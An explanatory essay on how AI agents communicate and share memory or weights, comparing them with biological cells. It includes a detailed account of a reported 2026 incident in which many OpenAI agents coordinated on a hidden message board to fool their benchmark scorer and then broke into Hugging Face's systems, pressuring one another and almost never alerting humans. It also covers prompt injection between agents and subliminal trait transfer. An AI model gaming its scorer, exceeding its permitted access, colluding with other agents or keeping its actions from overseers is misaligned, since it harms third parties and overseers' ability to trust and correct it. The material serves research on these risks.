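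Averaging also dilutes each message. With ten cars, a warning from one makes up only a ninth of what each of the others receives. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most messages at the junction were close to zero, as if the cars had learned to send signals only when they had something to report. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, lists later systems that tried to improve on this approach, some with gates and others with attention, a method that gives more weight to more relevant inputs.

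TarMAC, which Abhishek Das and colleagues published in 2019, uses attention to let agents target their messages. A sender attaches a short signature describing the kind of receiver the message is for. Each receiver produces a query describing what it needs, and the more closely the signature matches the query, the more weight the message gets. If one signature matches far better than the rest, the receiver gets almost nothing but that message, instead of a ninth of it. TarMAC did better than CommNet on a harder version of the junction task, so agents seem to benefit from choosing which messages reach whom. But a TarMAC receiver still gets a weighted sum that doesn't identify the senders, and the agents can exchange several rounds of messages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the source. Together, the two systems give no reason to think that losing the source is useful in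 itself.

In CommNet, the team's goal came from the reward, and the messages helped the agents achieve it without creating a new goal. Every agent received the same team reward regardless of its contribution, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues said it made no difference whether one saw the agents as having separate controllers or as pieces of one larger model.

### How language-model agents communicate

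Language-model agents still communicate mostly in natural-language text, according to *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Dai, Xiang and Yang, 2026). Researchers are also testing ways to pass internal states directly. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods. Text takes little bandwidth and works between different models. Its main disadvantage is that the receiving model has to process all of it from the beginning.

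Dai and colleagues distinguish two common arrangements. In a sequential system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hierarchical one, a central agent assigns work and the others report back to it. In both, a surrounding program typically copies one agent's output into another's context, often with a label for the sender. Agents can also leave text in a file or on a shared board for others to find.

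A message to a language-model agent enters the same context as the agent's instructions and its own earlier output, and models sometimes follow commands in text that they were only supposed to read. The sender's label is also text, so the receiver can't tell from the label alone whether it is genuine. Messages between these agents are normally labeled with a sender, but an agent may not treat a peer's request very differently from its own instructions.

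### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

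OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken in the required way, which left many agents with an impossible task. Some of these agents started looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave notes for one another in a system they all used. On 8 July, one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

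About 1,200 agents used the board by the end of 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Early on, they worked mostly on finding a general way to fool the program that scored them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Sharing information spread the mistake through the whole group, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that apparently did not exist.

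The attack grew out of this effort. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records showing how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one of them posted evidence of a way into part of the company's systems. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, and roughly 700 took part in all.

METR's account has limits that matter for any claim about a collective mind. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. METR warns that these analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about and may have exaggerated those agents' coordination. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the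 attack.

### Who said what on the board

The agents gave themselves names, and METR found that a name usually belonged to the same agent throughout. About 39 percent of the messages whose type METR could identify (24,778 of 63,363) were addressed as replies to or from particular agents, and METR suspects that its search missed many more. Agents also set up personal mailboxes, named the owner of each piece of shared work, and posted "holds" to ask others to leave something alone.

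Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another and triggering an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so others could check that each message came from whoever had first claimed the name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The attack on Hugging Face had peaked two days earlier, when nobody on the board could reliably prove who they were.

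Another agent had the opposite of Levin's false memory, in which a cell responds to an event in its neighbour as if the event were its own. A reset of the agent's working environment returned its memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. The agent then found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

These agents coordinated on a large scale while trying to preserve the source of each signal. Unlike fully merged cells in Levin's account, they could also keep secrets. One agent considered not posting a method because others might use it too soon, which could lead to the weakness being fixed. But METR noticed no agents free-riding by exploiting the board's work while contributing only to their own tasks. If agents that can hide information mostly share it anyway, something other than lost ownership must explain their cooperation.

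### Why about 500 agents did not join

Of the board's 1,200 users, 700 joined the attack. Most of the other 500 had probably stopped running before it began or arrived as it was ending, rather than refused to join. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 percent of them joined, so at most 53 stayed out. Agents that found the board during the attack also joined very quickly. METR does not break down the 500, and the figure of 700 comes from an automated search that may have missed some participants.

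At least one agent recognised another's uploads as malicious and decided to stay away. Others hesitated but continued, and one kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

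Its peers clearly influenced that agent, but most agents had more direct reasons to take part. METR's analysis agents classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
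| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, nearly every agent had a reason of its own to join, and only a quarter were following an assignment.

### One larger agent, or many similar ones

Some of what happened looks like the work of one larger agent. The board's projects outlasted the agents that worked on them. When the agent that founded the board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer became a major coordinator and at first sent perhaps a fifth of all assignments. In one project, agents tried to find out what the scorer did after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The first attempts faded out, but the coordinator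 revived the project under a series of new owners, and a recruit with help from several other agents eventually got some of this information back to the board. No agent could have found this out alone, because it would have stopped running before the information was available. METR also judges that the board reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself.

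Several agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, to produce information for the others. One agreed to such an experiment, tried to delay it, and seems to have decided to go through with it after another agent pressured it. Its reasoning included the sentence "We should obey collective." Agents also restrained one another. One wanted to email the owner of a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. A body restrains its cells in a somewhat similar way, and an outside observer might reasonably call the group of agents a single system that remembers, allocates work and sometimes stops itself.

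Another possible explanation for the same events is that many similar agents had much the same problem. About 95 percent of the participants ran one internal OpenAI model, and copies with identical weights may reach the same conclusion without being bound together. All the participants had tasks from the same benchmark and gained from a general way to fool the scorer. Agents with impossible tasks were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so they did not need to be connected to have that aim. A researcher at OpenAI told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they were so willing to take assignments from strangers.

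On this reading, the sacrifices are less impressive than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed their task was already lost. One agent decided to give up a large remaining budget only after reasoning that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer removed its own shortly before submitting, because it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10 percent and saw little benefit.

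The board's history before the attack also supports this reading. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 6 July, while responding to an earlier incident, OpenAI replaced the system that the agents were using, which erased all the messages on a previous board. It began launching new agents the next day, and within another day they had started another board. This resembles a flatworm regrowing its head, except that the new agents had no messages from the old board to work from. The tendency to build a board must therefore have come from the agents themselves or their circumstances.

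The third question for any binding mechanism is whether the whole defends a goal that no member holds. "Find a general way to fool the scorer" doesn't qualify, because many agents stated that goal in their own reasoning. Each of them held it, much as every cell in Shreesha and Levin's simulated face has its own instruction. Sacrificing one's own task to help the collective is a better candidate, since the assigned task gave no agent a reason to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But the agents that made sacrifices explained in their reasoning that they wanted to help the others, so this goal too belonged to individual members. The case for treating the group as a larger agent is therefore much stronger for what it could sense and do than for what it wanted.

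Something close to an experiment occurred at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. They included all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Work on Hugging Face fell sharply, and by the next day the remaining agents had a new prominent coordinator and had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. The group had replaced a lost part and carried on, which supporters of the larger-agent reading can cite as evidence. But the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, which gave each remaining agent its own reason to try something else, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

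One experiment would test whether agents on a board still take risks for the group when their tasks are unrelated and no single discovery could help them all. Another would run the same agents without a board and count how many attempt a similar attack alone. METR could not run either experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.

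## Shared context and shared internal states among AI agents

Agents share context when several of them read the same working memory while they run, so whatever one adds is available to the others. On a message board, by contrast, an agent chooses what to post. The shared memory can be text that names the author of each entry, such as a project log, or text without names, such as a notes file that anyone can edit. Developers can also let agents read each other's KV caches instead of text.

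Even in plain text, leaving out the names of the agents that wrote shared notes can make a reader overconfident. Suppose an agent thinks a server is equally likely to be up or down, then finds a note saying it is down. If such a note is four times as likely to appear when the server really is down, the agent should be 80 percent confident that it is. Two such notes from different observers would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if one agent wrote both notes after a single look at the server, the reader should stay at 80 percent, and without names it can't tell which case applies. The reader may even have written one of the notes itself and mistake its own earlier guess for confirmation.

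### How a model reads its cache

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of the model's layers, the KV cache holds a key and a value for every token so far. To produce the next token, a layer computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what it needs at that point. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, give the standard formula:

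attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q·K / √d) · V

Here q is the query, K and V are the stored keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the cache holds two of the agent's own entries, with scores of 1 and 0 after the division by √d, and one entry copied from another agent, with a score of 2. The attention weights are then about 24, 9 and 67 percent, so about two thirds of what the layer takes from memory comes from the other agent. The formula has no term for who produced an entry, which makes a shared cache the closest AI counterpart to a gap junction.

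The comparison with cells works well only for copies of one model, because the weights determine what the numbers in a cache mean. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) had models of different sizes from the Qwen3 family answer multiple-choice questions from each other's caches. On one science benchmark, a model with 4 billion weights scored 83 percent with the cache of a model with 8 billion, against 87 percent with its own. The larger model scored only 39 percent with the smaller model's cache, against 91 percent with its own. The two smallest models both fell to about 24 percent, which is what guessing would give. Unlike a calcium ion, which is the same in every cell, a cache is mostly useless to a different model unless developers train a translator between the two.

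An agent can't always replace its own cache with a similar one, even one from a copy of the same model. Deng and colleagues replaced a model's keys with the most similar keys it had produced while reading other texts. The substitutes were close to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means that two keys point in the same direction), but the model answered none of 200 questions correctly. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the cache entries, so small errors in the keys can shift weight to the wrong tokens. The results were much better when an agent kept its own cache and read another agent's alongside it.

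### What can still mark the source

A receiver may still be able to tell whose states it is reading, even though the formula does not identify their owner. Each entry in a cache depends on everything before it, including the instruction that gave the agent its role, so a state computed after an instruction to criticise a plan may carry traces of that instruction. If the transferred cache includes the instruction's own entries, the receiver can read those too.

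Position can also indicate which agent wrote what. Many models record the order of tokens by rotating each key through an angle that grows with its place in the text. Developers can undo the rotation and apply a new one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *See What I See, Know What I Think* with the caches of two agents that had read different documents. They joined the caches end to end and numbered the entries consecutively, so the receiver got what looked like one continuous memory. Other systems keep each agent's part in a fixed place, so the order reliably shows who wrote each part.

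Cache entries also stay separate, whereas the contents of two coupled cells mix. The sender keeps its entries, and the receiver gets a complete copy of each. Khare's main method is closer to what happens in tissue. It blends two caches number by number instead of placing them side by side, so an entry of 4 in one cache and 2 in the other becomes 3 in an even mixture. The receiver cannot recover the two originals from the result. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered from a roughly even blend of its own cache and the 8-billion-parameter model's, it did slightly better than either model alone on all four benchmarks. Both models had read the same question, so the benefit may be like that of averaging two people's estimates. Khare also tried nine mixtures and picked the best for each benchmark, which slightly inflates the result.

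### Passing a cache down a chain of agents

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built LatentMAS, a team of agents that exchange caches instead of written messages. In one version, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each of the first three takes the output of its last layer, adjusts it slightly to resemble an ordinary token, and feeds it back in as the next input, repeating this for up to 80 steps without producing any words. The system then puts the agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's, and the solver writes the answer. In another version, agents for mathematics, science and code work separately and a fourth combines their caches.

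Across nine benchmarks, the team scored higher on average than the same team using text, by 2.8 percent in the chain and 4.6 percent in the other arrangement, and ran about four times as fast. The gains were uneven, and on a set of school mathematics problems the smallest model did better with text, at 89.8 percent against 88.2. On a competition set with only 30 problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's 3.4-point advantage amounts to one more correct answer.

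Zou and colleagues also prove that an agent given its predecessor's cache produces the same output as if it had received the predecessor's output directly as input. They present this as a guarantee that no information is lost. It also means the receiver learns no more from the cache of an ordinary text than it would from reading that text in the same context, though the transfer saves it from processing the text again. Any further advantage has to come from the wordless steps, whose states can hold more than a token does, and from the predecessor's input, which a text message may leave out.

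### Workers that write into one cache

In LatentMAS, information passes only down the chain, whereas a gap junction can carry signals both ways. Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025), in *Hogwild! Inference*, ran several copies of one model on the same problem at once, with a shared cache that updated as they wrote. The copies could read each other's tokens as soon as they appeared, "as though these were their own previously generated tokens".

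The system still marks who wrote what by giving the workers names such as Alice and Bob and putting a header with the name and a step number before every paragraph. Each worker's own unfinished paragraph comes last in its cache, so Alice's cache contains the finished history, then Bob's unfinished paragraph, then her own. The instructions explain this arrangement and suggest that the workers cooperate.

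The workers could divide a task without training for it. On 817 hard mathematics problems, two workers reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than one, and more workers usually helped further. Rodionov and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the first part of each transcript for cooperation on a scale from 1 to 6. Workers that could read each other's tokens immediately scored higher than workers that could read only finished paragraphs, and those that could not read each other's text showed essentially no cooperation. The smallest models did badly because the extra text distracted them.

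Workers did not always use a discovery that was in their memory. They were often too absorbed in their own reasoning to notice that another worker had found a mistake or already solved their part. The researchers therefore interrupted a random worker every thousand tokens to ask whether it was doing redundant work. The workers often noticed when asked, but not always. This is a problem for any simple claim that a shared memory makes one mind. Levin's argument assumes that a signal takes effect once it enters a cell, but an entry in a model's cache can have almost no effect if its key does not match the model's current query.

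### Agents that know different things

When every agent has the same question and the same information, it is hard to tell whether they share a memory or just have similar ones. A better test gives them different evidence. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) split the evidence for each of 65 questions among several specialist agents, so that none had all of it. A coordinator then answered using either a short written statement from each specialist or the specialists' full caches. It gave the exact answer to 15 questions (23.1%) with the written statements and 22 (33.8%) with the caches.

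A difference of seven questions could easily be chance (p = 0.14), but larger runs make chance an unlikely explanation. On 7,405 questions from another benchmark, the same model scored 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text. But the comparison gives the caches an advantage, because they contained everything the specialists had read, at about 279 megabytes per question in the smaller test, while the text contained only their brief statements. A single model that received all the evidence as text answered 18 of the 65 questions, close enough to the 22 answered with caches that the caches may have contributed little besides the evidence.

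Brito and Baquero also tested whether particular specialists mattered. Of the 21 questions the coordinator answered correctly with caches, it got 10 wrong when they removed one specialist. This is good evidence that the coordinator used the contents of individual caches. The result was similar with text, where 7 of 16 correct answers depended on one specialist.

Deng and colleagues used a cleaner design, in which one copy of a model read a passage and a second copy read the same passage with the answer blanked out. On its own, the second copy got 18 percent of the questions right, compared with 66.5 percent when it could read the full passage. When it could also use the first copy's cache, it scored far above 18 percent without any training. After the researchers trained a small addition that helped it read the extra cache, it did as well as it had with the full passage. The second copy could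 therefore use information that only the first had read, much as a cell may respond to damage to a neighboring cell.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, two agents each read some documents before anyone asked a question. A third agent then received their caches, along with the question and some irrelevant documents. It did better than when it received text messages instead of caches, and also better than when it received all the documents directly. The second result is somewhat suspicious, because the two readers did not know the question, so their caches could hardly contain more relevant information than the documents did. Some of the improvement may have come from training, since Chen and colleagues had trained the connection on this type of task.

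### The mismatched-message test

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested directly whether such improvements come from the message. They measured a receiver's accuracy three times: with the message that the sender produced for the current question (M), with a message that it produced for an unrelated question (D), and with no message (R). Two differences follow:

system gain = M − R

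pairing gain = M − D

The system gain measures how much the whole arrangement helps, and the pairing gain measures how much of that help depends on receiving the right message. If the receiver uses the sender's memory, replacing that memory with one of something else should worsen performance.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to LatentMAS and to Cache-to-Cache, a 2025 method in which a trained adapter merges one model's cache into another's. They then built and tested their own channel, Draft-KV. The table gives the results in percentage points.

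| Method | Benchmark | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache | OpenBookQA (science facts) | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| Cache-to-Cache | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4.86 | 0.60 |
| Draft-KV | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 40.59 | 41.64 |

With Cache-to-Cache, the receiver did about as well when the message was about something else entirely. Wu and colleagues also averaged the adapter's output over many mismatched messages, leaving only the part that doesn't depend on the message. The receiver kept 93 to 96 percent of its accuracy, but that includes questions it could answer without help. It kept between 73 and 86 percent of the gain from Cache-to-Cache. These figures come from one method and one pair of small models. When the researchers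 trained more adapters themselves, the right message made no clear difference in 13 of 20 comparisons and a difference of a few points in the other seven.

The most likely explanation is that training the adapter also trained the receiver, in effect, to answer multiple-choice questions better. LatentMAS involves no training, so its gain must come from something else, perhaps the extra computation steps. In either case, a team can score higher than its members without any of them learning anything from the others. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could easily mistake the higher score for evidence of a shared memory.

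The test has its own weakness: the sender and receiver both read the same question, so the receiver has little need of the sender's cache. Chen and colleagues had one copy of a model pass its cache to another and deleted parts of the cache. When the receiver could also read the question, it needed only 10 of the cache's 288 parts to score 88.3 percent on school mathematics, against 91.7 percent with all of them. When it could not read the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. A tiny pairing gain therefore shows that the receiver did not depend on the message in that task, but it might still depend on one when the sender has information it lacks.

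Draft-KV shows that a channel between different models can carry content even when both have the question. The sender drafts an answer, and the receiver gets the internal states from that draft. A very small model scored 78 percent with the right draft from a much larger one, 36 percent with the wrong draft and 37 percent alone. This is clearly communication, but it looks more like a weak model getting the answer from a strong one than two agents pooling their experiences.

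### Internal states compared with text

If sharing internal states binds agents more closely than sharing text does, agents that share them should perform better together. Wu and colleagues found that Draft-KV beat sending the same draft as text in 33 of 35 comparisons, by 5.85 points on average. In other studies, the advantage tends to disappear. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wenzel in which the internal channel matched text but never exceeded it, and an audit by Zhang and Emu which found that agents can appear to communicate while the channel carries little information. In Khare's experiments, one-sentence text hints from the 4-billion-parameter model helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than blended caches did on all four benchmarks.

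Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Blocks*, produced internal messages in a single step. Their agents scored within 0.15 points of agents using text on average, while running 8.6 times as fast. Speed matters when agents communicate heavily, as in an OpenAI project the paper mentions, where agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the motion of fluids. But sending much the same content faster saves time and money, and is little evidence of whether the agents have become one system.

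Sharing more of the internal state can also make agents perform worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, had agents pass on the cache from only one chosen layer. This beat passing on every layer by up to 23.3 points and performed about as well as communicating in text. They suggest that using one layer filters out information that distracts the receiving agent. Relying on a common memory is also risky because a corrupted cache can mislead every agent that reads it.

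### Whether a model can recognise its own text

Owner-wiping in an AI agent would mean that it cannot tell its own contributions from another's. Models have some ability to recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models more accurately than chance. Ackerman and Panickssery then found that the chat-trained version of a small Llama 3 model could tell its own text from text by people, while the version without chat training could not. They also found a pattern in the model's internal states that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model claim or deny that it wrote a text.

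This ability would be of little use among copies of one model. If an agent recognises its own text by style, it should also mistake its copies' text for its own, because they write in the same way. A worker in *Hogwild! Inference* would have to identify its own text from the headers, the order of the text, or its memory of what it was doing.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied something close to that kind of memory in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered no. When he also planted the matching concept in its internal states at an earlier point, it more often answered yes, and sometimes gave a reason for the word. The model seems to have judged whether it meant the word partly by checking whether the word fitted its earlier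 internal states.

A transferred cache supplies such earlier states. An agent that reads only another agent's text may find no trace of having intended it, whereas an agent that receives the cache also gets the states that led to the text. It might then mistake the other agent's words for its own, which would parallel Levin's false memory much more closely than the accuracy results do. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving a copy another copy's reply, first as text and then as a cache, with the same role instructions and no names, and asking it each time whether it wrote the reply. If it claimed the reply more often with the cache, the transfer would have removed a cue for telling its own words from another copy's that remains when only text is shared.

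### Whether a common memory supplies a goal

A shared cache can extend what an agent responds to, as when one copy answers from a passage that another copy read. It can also hide which agent the information came from if developers leave out the agents' names and renumber the positions, though few have reason to. Neither effect gives the group a goal of its own. In LatentMAS, every agent receives the question, and in *Hogwild! Inference*, every worker starts its context with the same problem. If the workers stopped sharing a cache, each would keep trying to solve the problem alone.

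The workers develop a plan that was not in any of their instructions. Rodionov and colleagues report that workers agree on who will do what, point out each other's errors and change the plan when it fails. But each worker can read the whole plan once it is in the common cache, so a worker that lost its partners could continue it alone.

It is hard to create a goal that belongs to the group alone through shared context, because each agent can hold any goal written into a memory that they all read in full. A flatworm cell, by contrast, is exposed only to the voltages and molecules around it. Agents would come closer to this if each could read only a small part of the memory, near its own work, and the target depended on how the parts fit together. An experimenter could then erase a section and see whether the agents restored it, even though none of them had ever read the whole memory.

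## Shared weights: many copies of one model

Copies of one model can behave alike without exchanging messages or reading a common memory, because they all run the same calculation. Apart from some randomness in word choice, a copy's output is f(W, c), where W is the weights that all copies share and c is that copy's own context. Whatever a copy encounters while it runs goes only into c, so if one copy discovers that a server is down, the others still treat the server as working.

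Copies of one model share dispositions but no experiences, much like cells with a common genome. A person's skin and liver cells have nearly the same genes, but they act as parts of one body only because signals pass between them. The halves of a divided embryo become two animals despite their common genome, and identical twins can compete with each other.

*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) describes an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system, and asks whether a clone planted elsewhere would count as part of it. An evolutionary definition based on relatedness might include the clone, but a definition based on goals would not, because the clone shares no roots with the grove that would let damage to one affect the other.

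Weights contain much more than a genome does, since they include the languages, facts and habits the model acquired in training. A better comparison might be twins who had lived exactly the same life until this morning. They would agree about almost everything, but by evening each would know things the other did not.

### Frozen, pooled and specialised copies

Most copies in use are frozen, meaning nothing they do changes their weights. Each frozen copy has its own experiences, which disappear when it stops unless someone saves them.

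Developers can also pool those experiences by training the common weights on records of what many copies did. In the simplest version, each record yields an adjustment d that would have improved that copy's behaviour, and training applies the average:

new W = old W + (d1 + d2 + … + dN) / N

Suppose training on one copy's record would raise a weight by 0.4, and training on another's would lower it by 0.2. Averaging the two changes raises the weight by 0.1, the same result as if each record alone would have raised it by 0.1. Every copy started from the new weights then acts on both experiences, but the weight does not show whose experience changed it. Pooled training is therefore a slow shared memory that mostly doesn't preserve which copy had which experience. Some of that information may survive, because the model can also learn a copy's name or an unusual event from a record that includes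 it.

Training new weights on records of the copies' experiences obscures which copy had each experience more thoroughly than a message does, but it is closer to inheritance than to a gap junction. A calcium ion that crosses a gap junction affects a neighbour that is alive at the same time, whereas the copies that had the experiences have usually stopped running before the new weights are ready. The developers also choose which records to use and what counts as an improvement, so much of the self-correcting loop is outside the copies.

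Copies can also take on different roles, as cells do when they become skin or liver. An instruction in the context is enough to make one copy a critic and another a planner, and removing the instruction removes the role. Further training gives a more lasting specialisation. A common method is LoRA, which freezes the original weights W0 and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

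W = W0 + (α/r)·B·A

B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α scales the addition. For a square block of weights with 4,096 rows, an addition of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the block. Specialists made this way share the same W0 and differ only in the addition. They still need a way to coordinate, as did the simulated cells that ran identical neural networks and exchanged molecules.

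### Copies that make the same mistakes

Identical weights do tie the copies' behaviour together, including their errors. Suppose five voters each answer 20 percent of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong is:

10·0.2³·0.8² + 5·0.2⁴·0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five voters are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8 percent of the time. If the five always err together, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, so four of the voters add nothing.

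Copies of one model usually fall between these cases, because they choose words partly by chance. Suppose a fifth of the questions mislead the model, so that each copy gets those wrong 80 percent of the time and the others wrong 5 percent of the time. A single copy is still wrong 20 percent of the time. A majority of five is wrong 18.9 percent of the time, but adding many more copies brings the figure back toward 20 percent, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the misleading questions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

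*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when a model makes rough numerical estimates, its repeated answers to a question share the same error. When the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, the remaining variation was essentially uncorrelated. Averaging the answers of many copies therefore removes the random variation but leaves the shared error.

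Giving copies different roles does not necessarily help. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to improve voting on competition mathematics by assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. The idea failed. The paper estimates the value of a committee with a standard formula:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

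N is the number of voters, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight voters are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes, so identical weights cannot be the only cause of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the other, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 12.7 percent for random choice. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, had the same basic design, or were more accurate. Two models from different companies, with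 no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

The random baseline somewhat exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even two strangers would choose the same one more often than chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because it was attractive. But shared errors reduce a committee's accuracy just as much whatever their cause. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

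Later studies of models used as judges found the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

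This correlation doesn't require contact between the models, just as two clocks with the same manufacturing fault can both run late and still be separate clocks.

Still, similarity can partly replace communication. Kulveit argues that a system that expects similar systems to choose as it does can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who are certain to choose alike will get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so each seems to have a reason to cooperate. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Critics reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting still yields more whatever the other does.

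Sharing weights helps much less when copies need to do different things. Two identical copies that meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side. The CommNet agents that had to pull different levers faced this problem and appear to have solved it by sending their ID numbers. Copies with the same weights can divide work only if something else distinguishes them, such as a name, a message or a random choice.

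### A trait that passes through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the usual procedure.

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
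3. They train a "student", which starts from the same model without the instruction about cats, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the teacher's.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In one version with wolves, a Qwen student model mentioned a wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent before training.

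A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why a common starting point can matter. Its answers about numbers depend on a + b, and its preference for cats depends on a alone. Training one copy, the teacher, to prefer cats raises its a by 1, which also shifts its answers about numbers by 1. A second copy, the student, starts from the original weights and trains only on the teacher's answers about numbers. Both weights affect those answers equally, so training raises each by 0.5, and the student's preference for cats rises by 0.5 although no cat appeared in its data. If another model's answers about numbers depended on b and c instead, the same training would leave its preference for cats unchanged.

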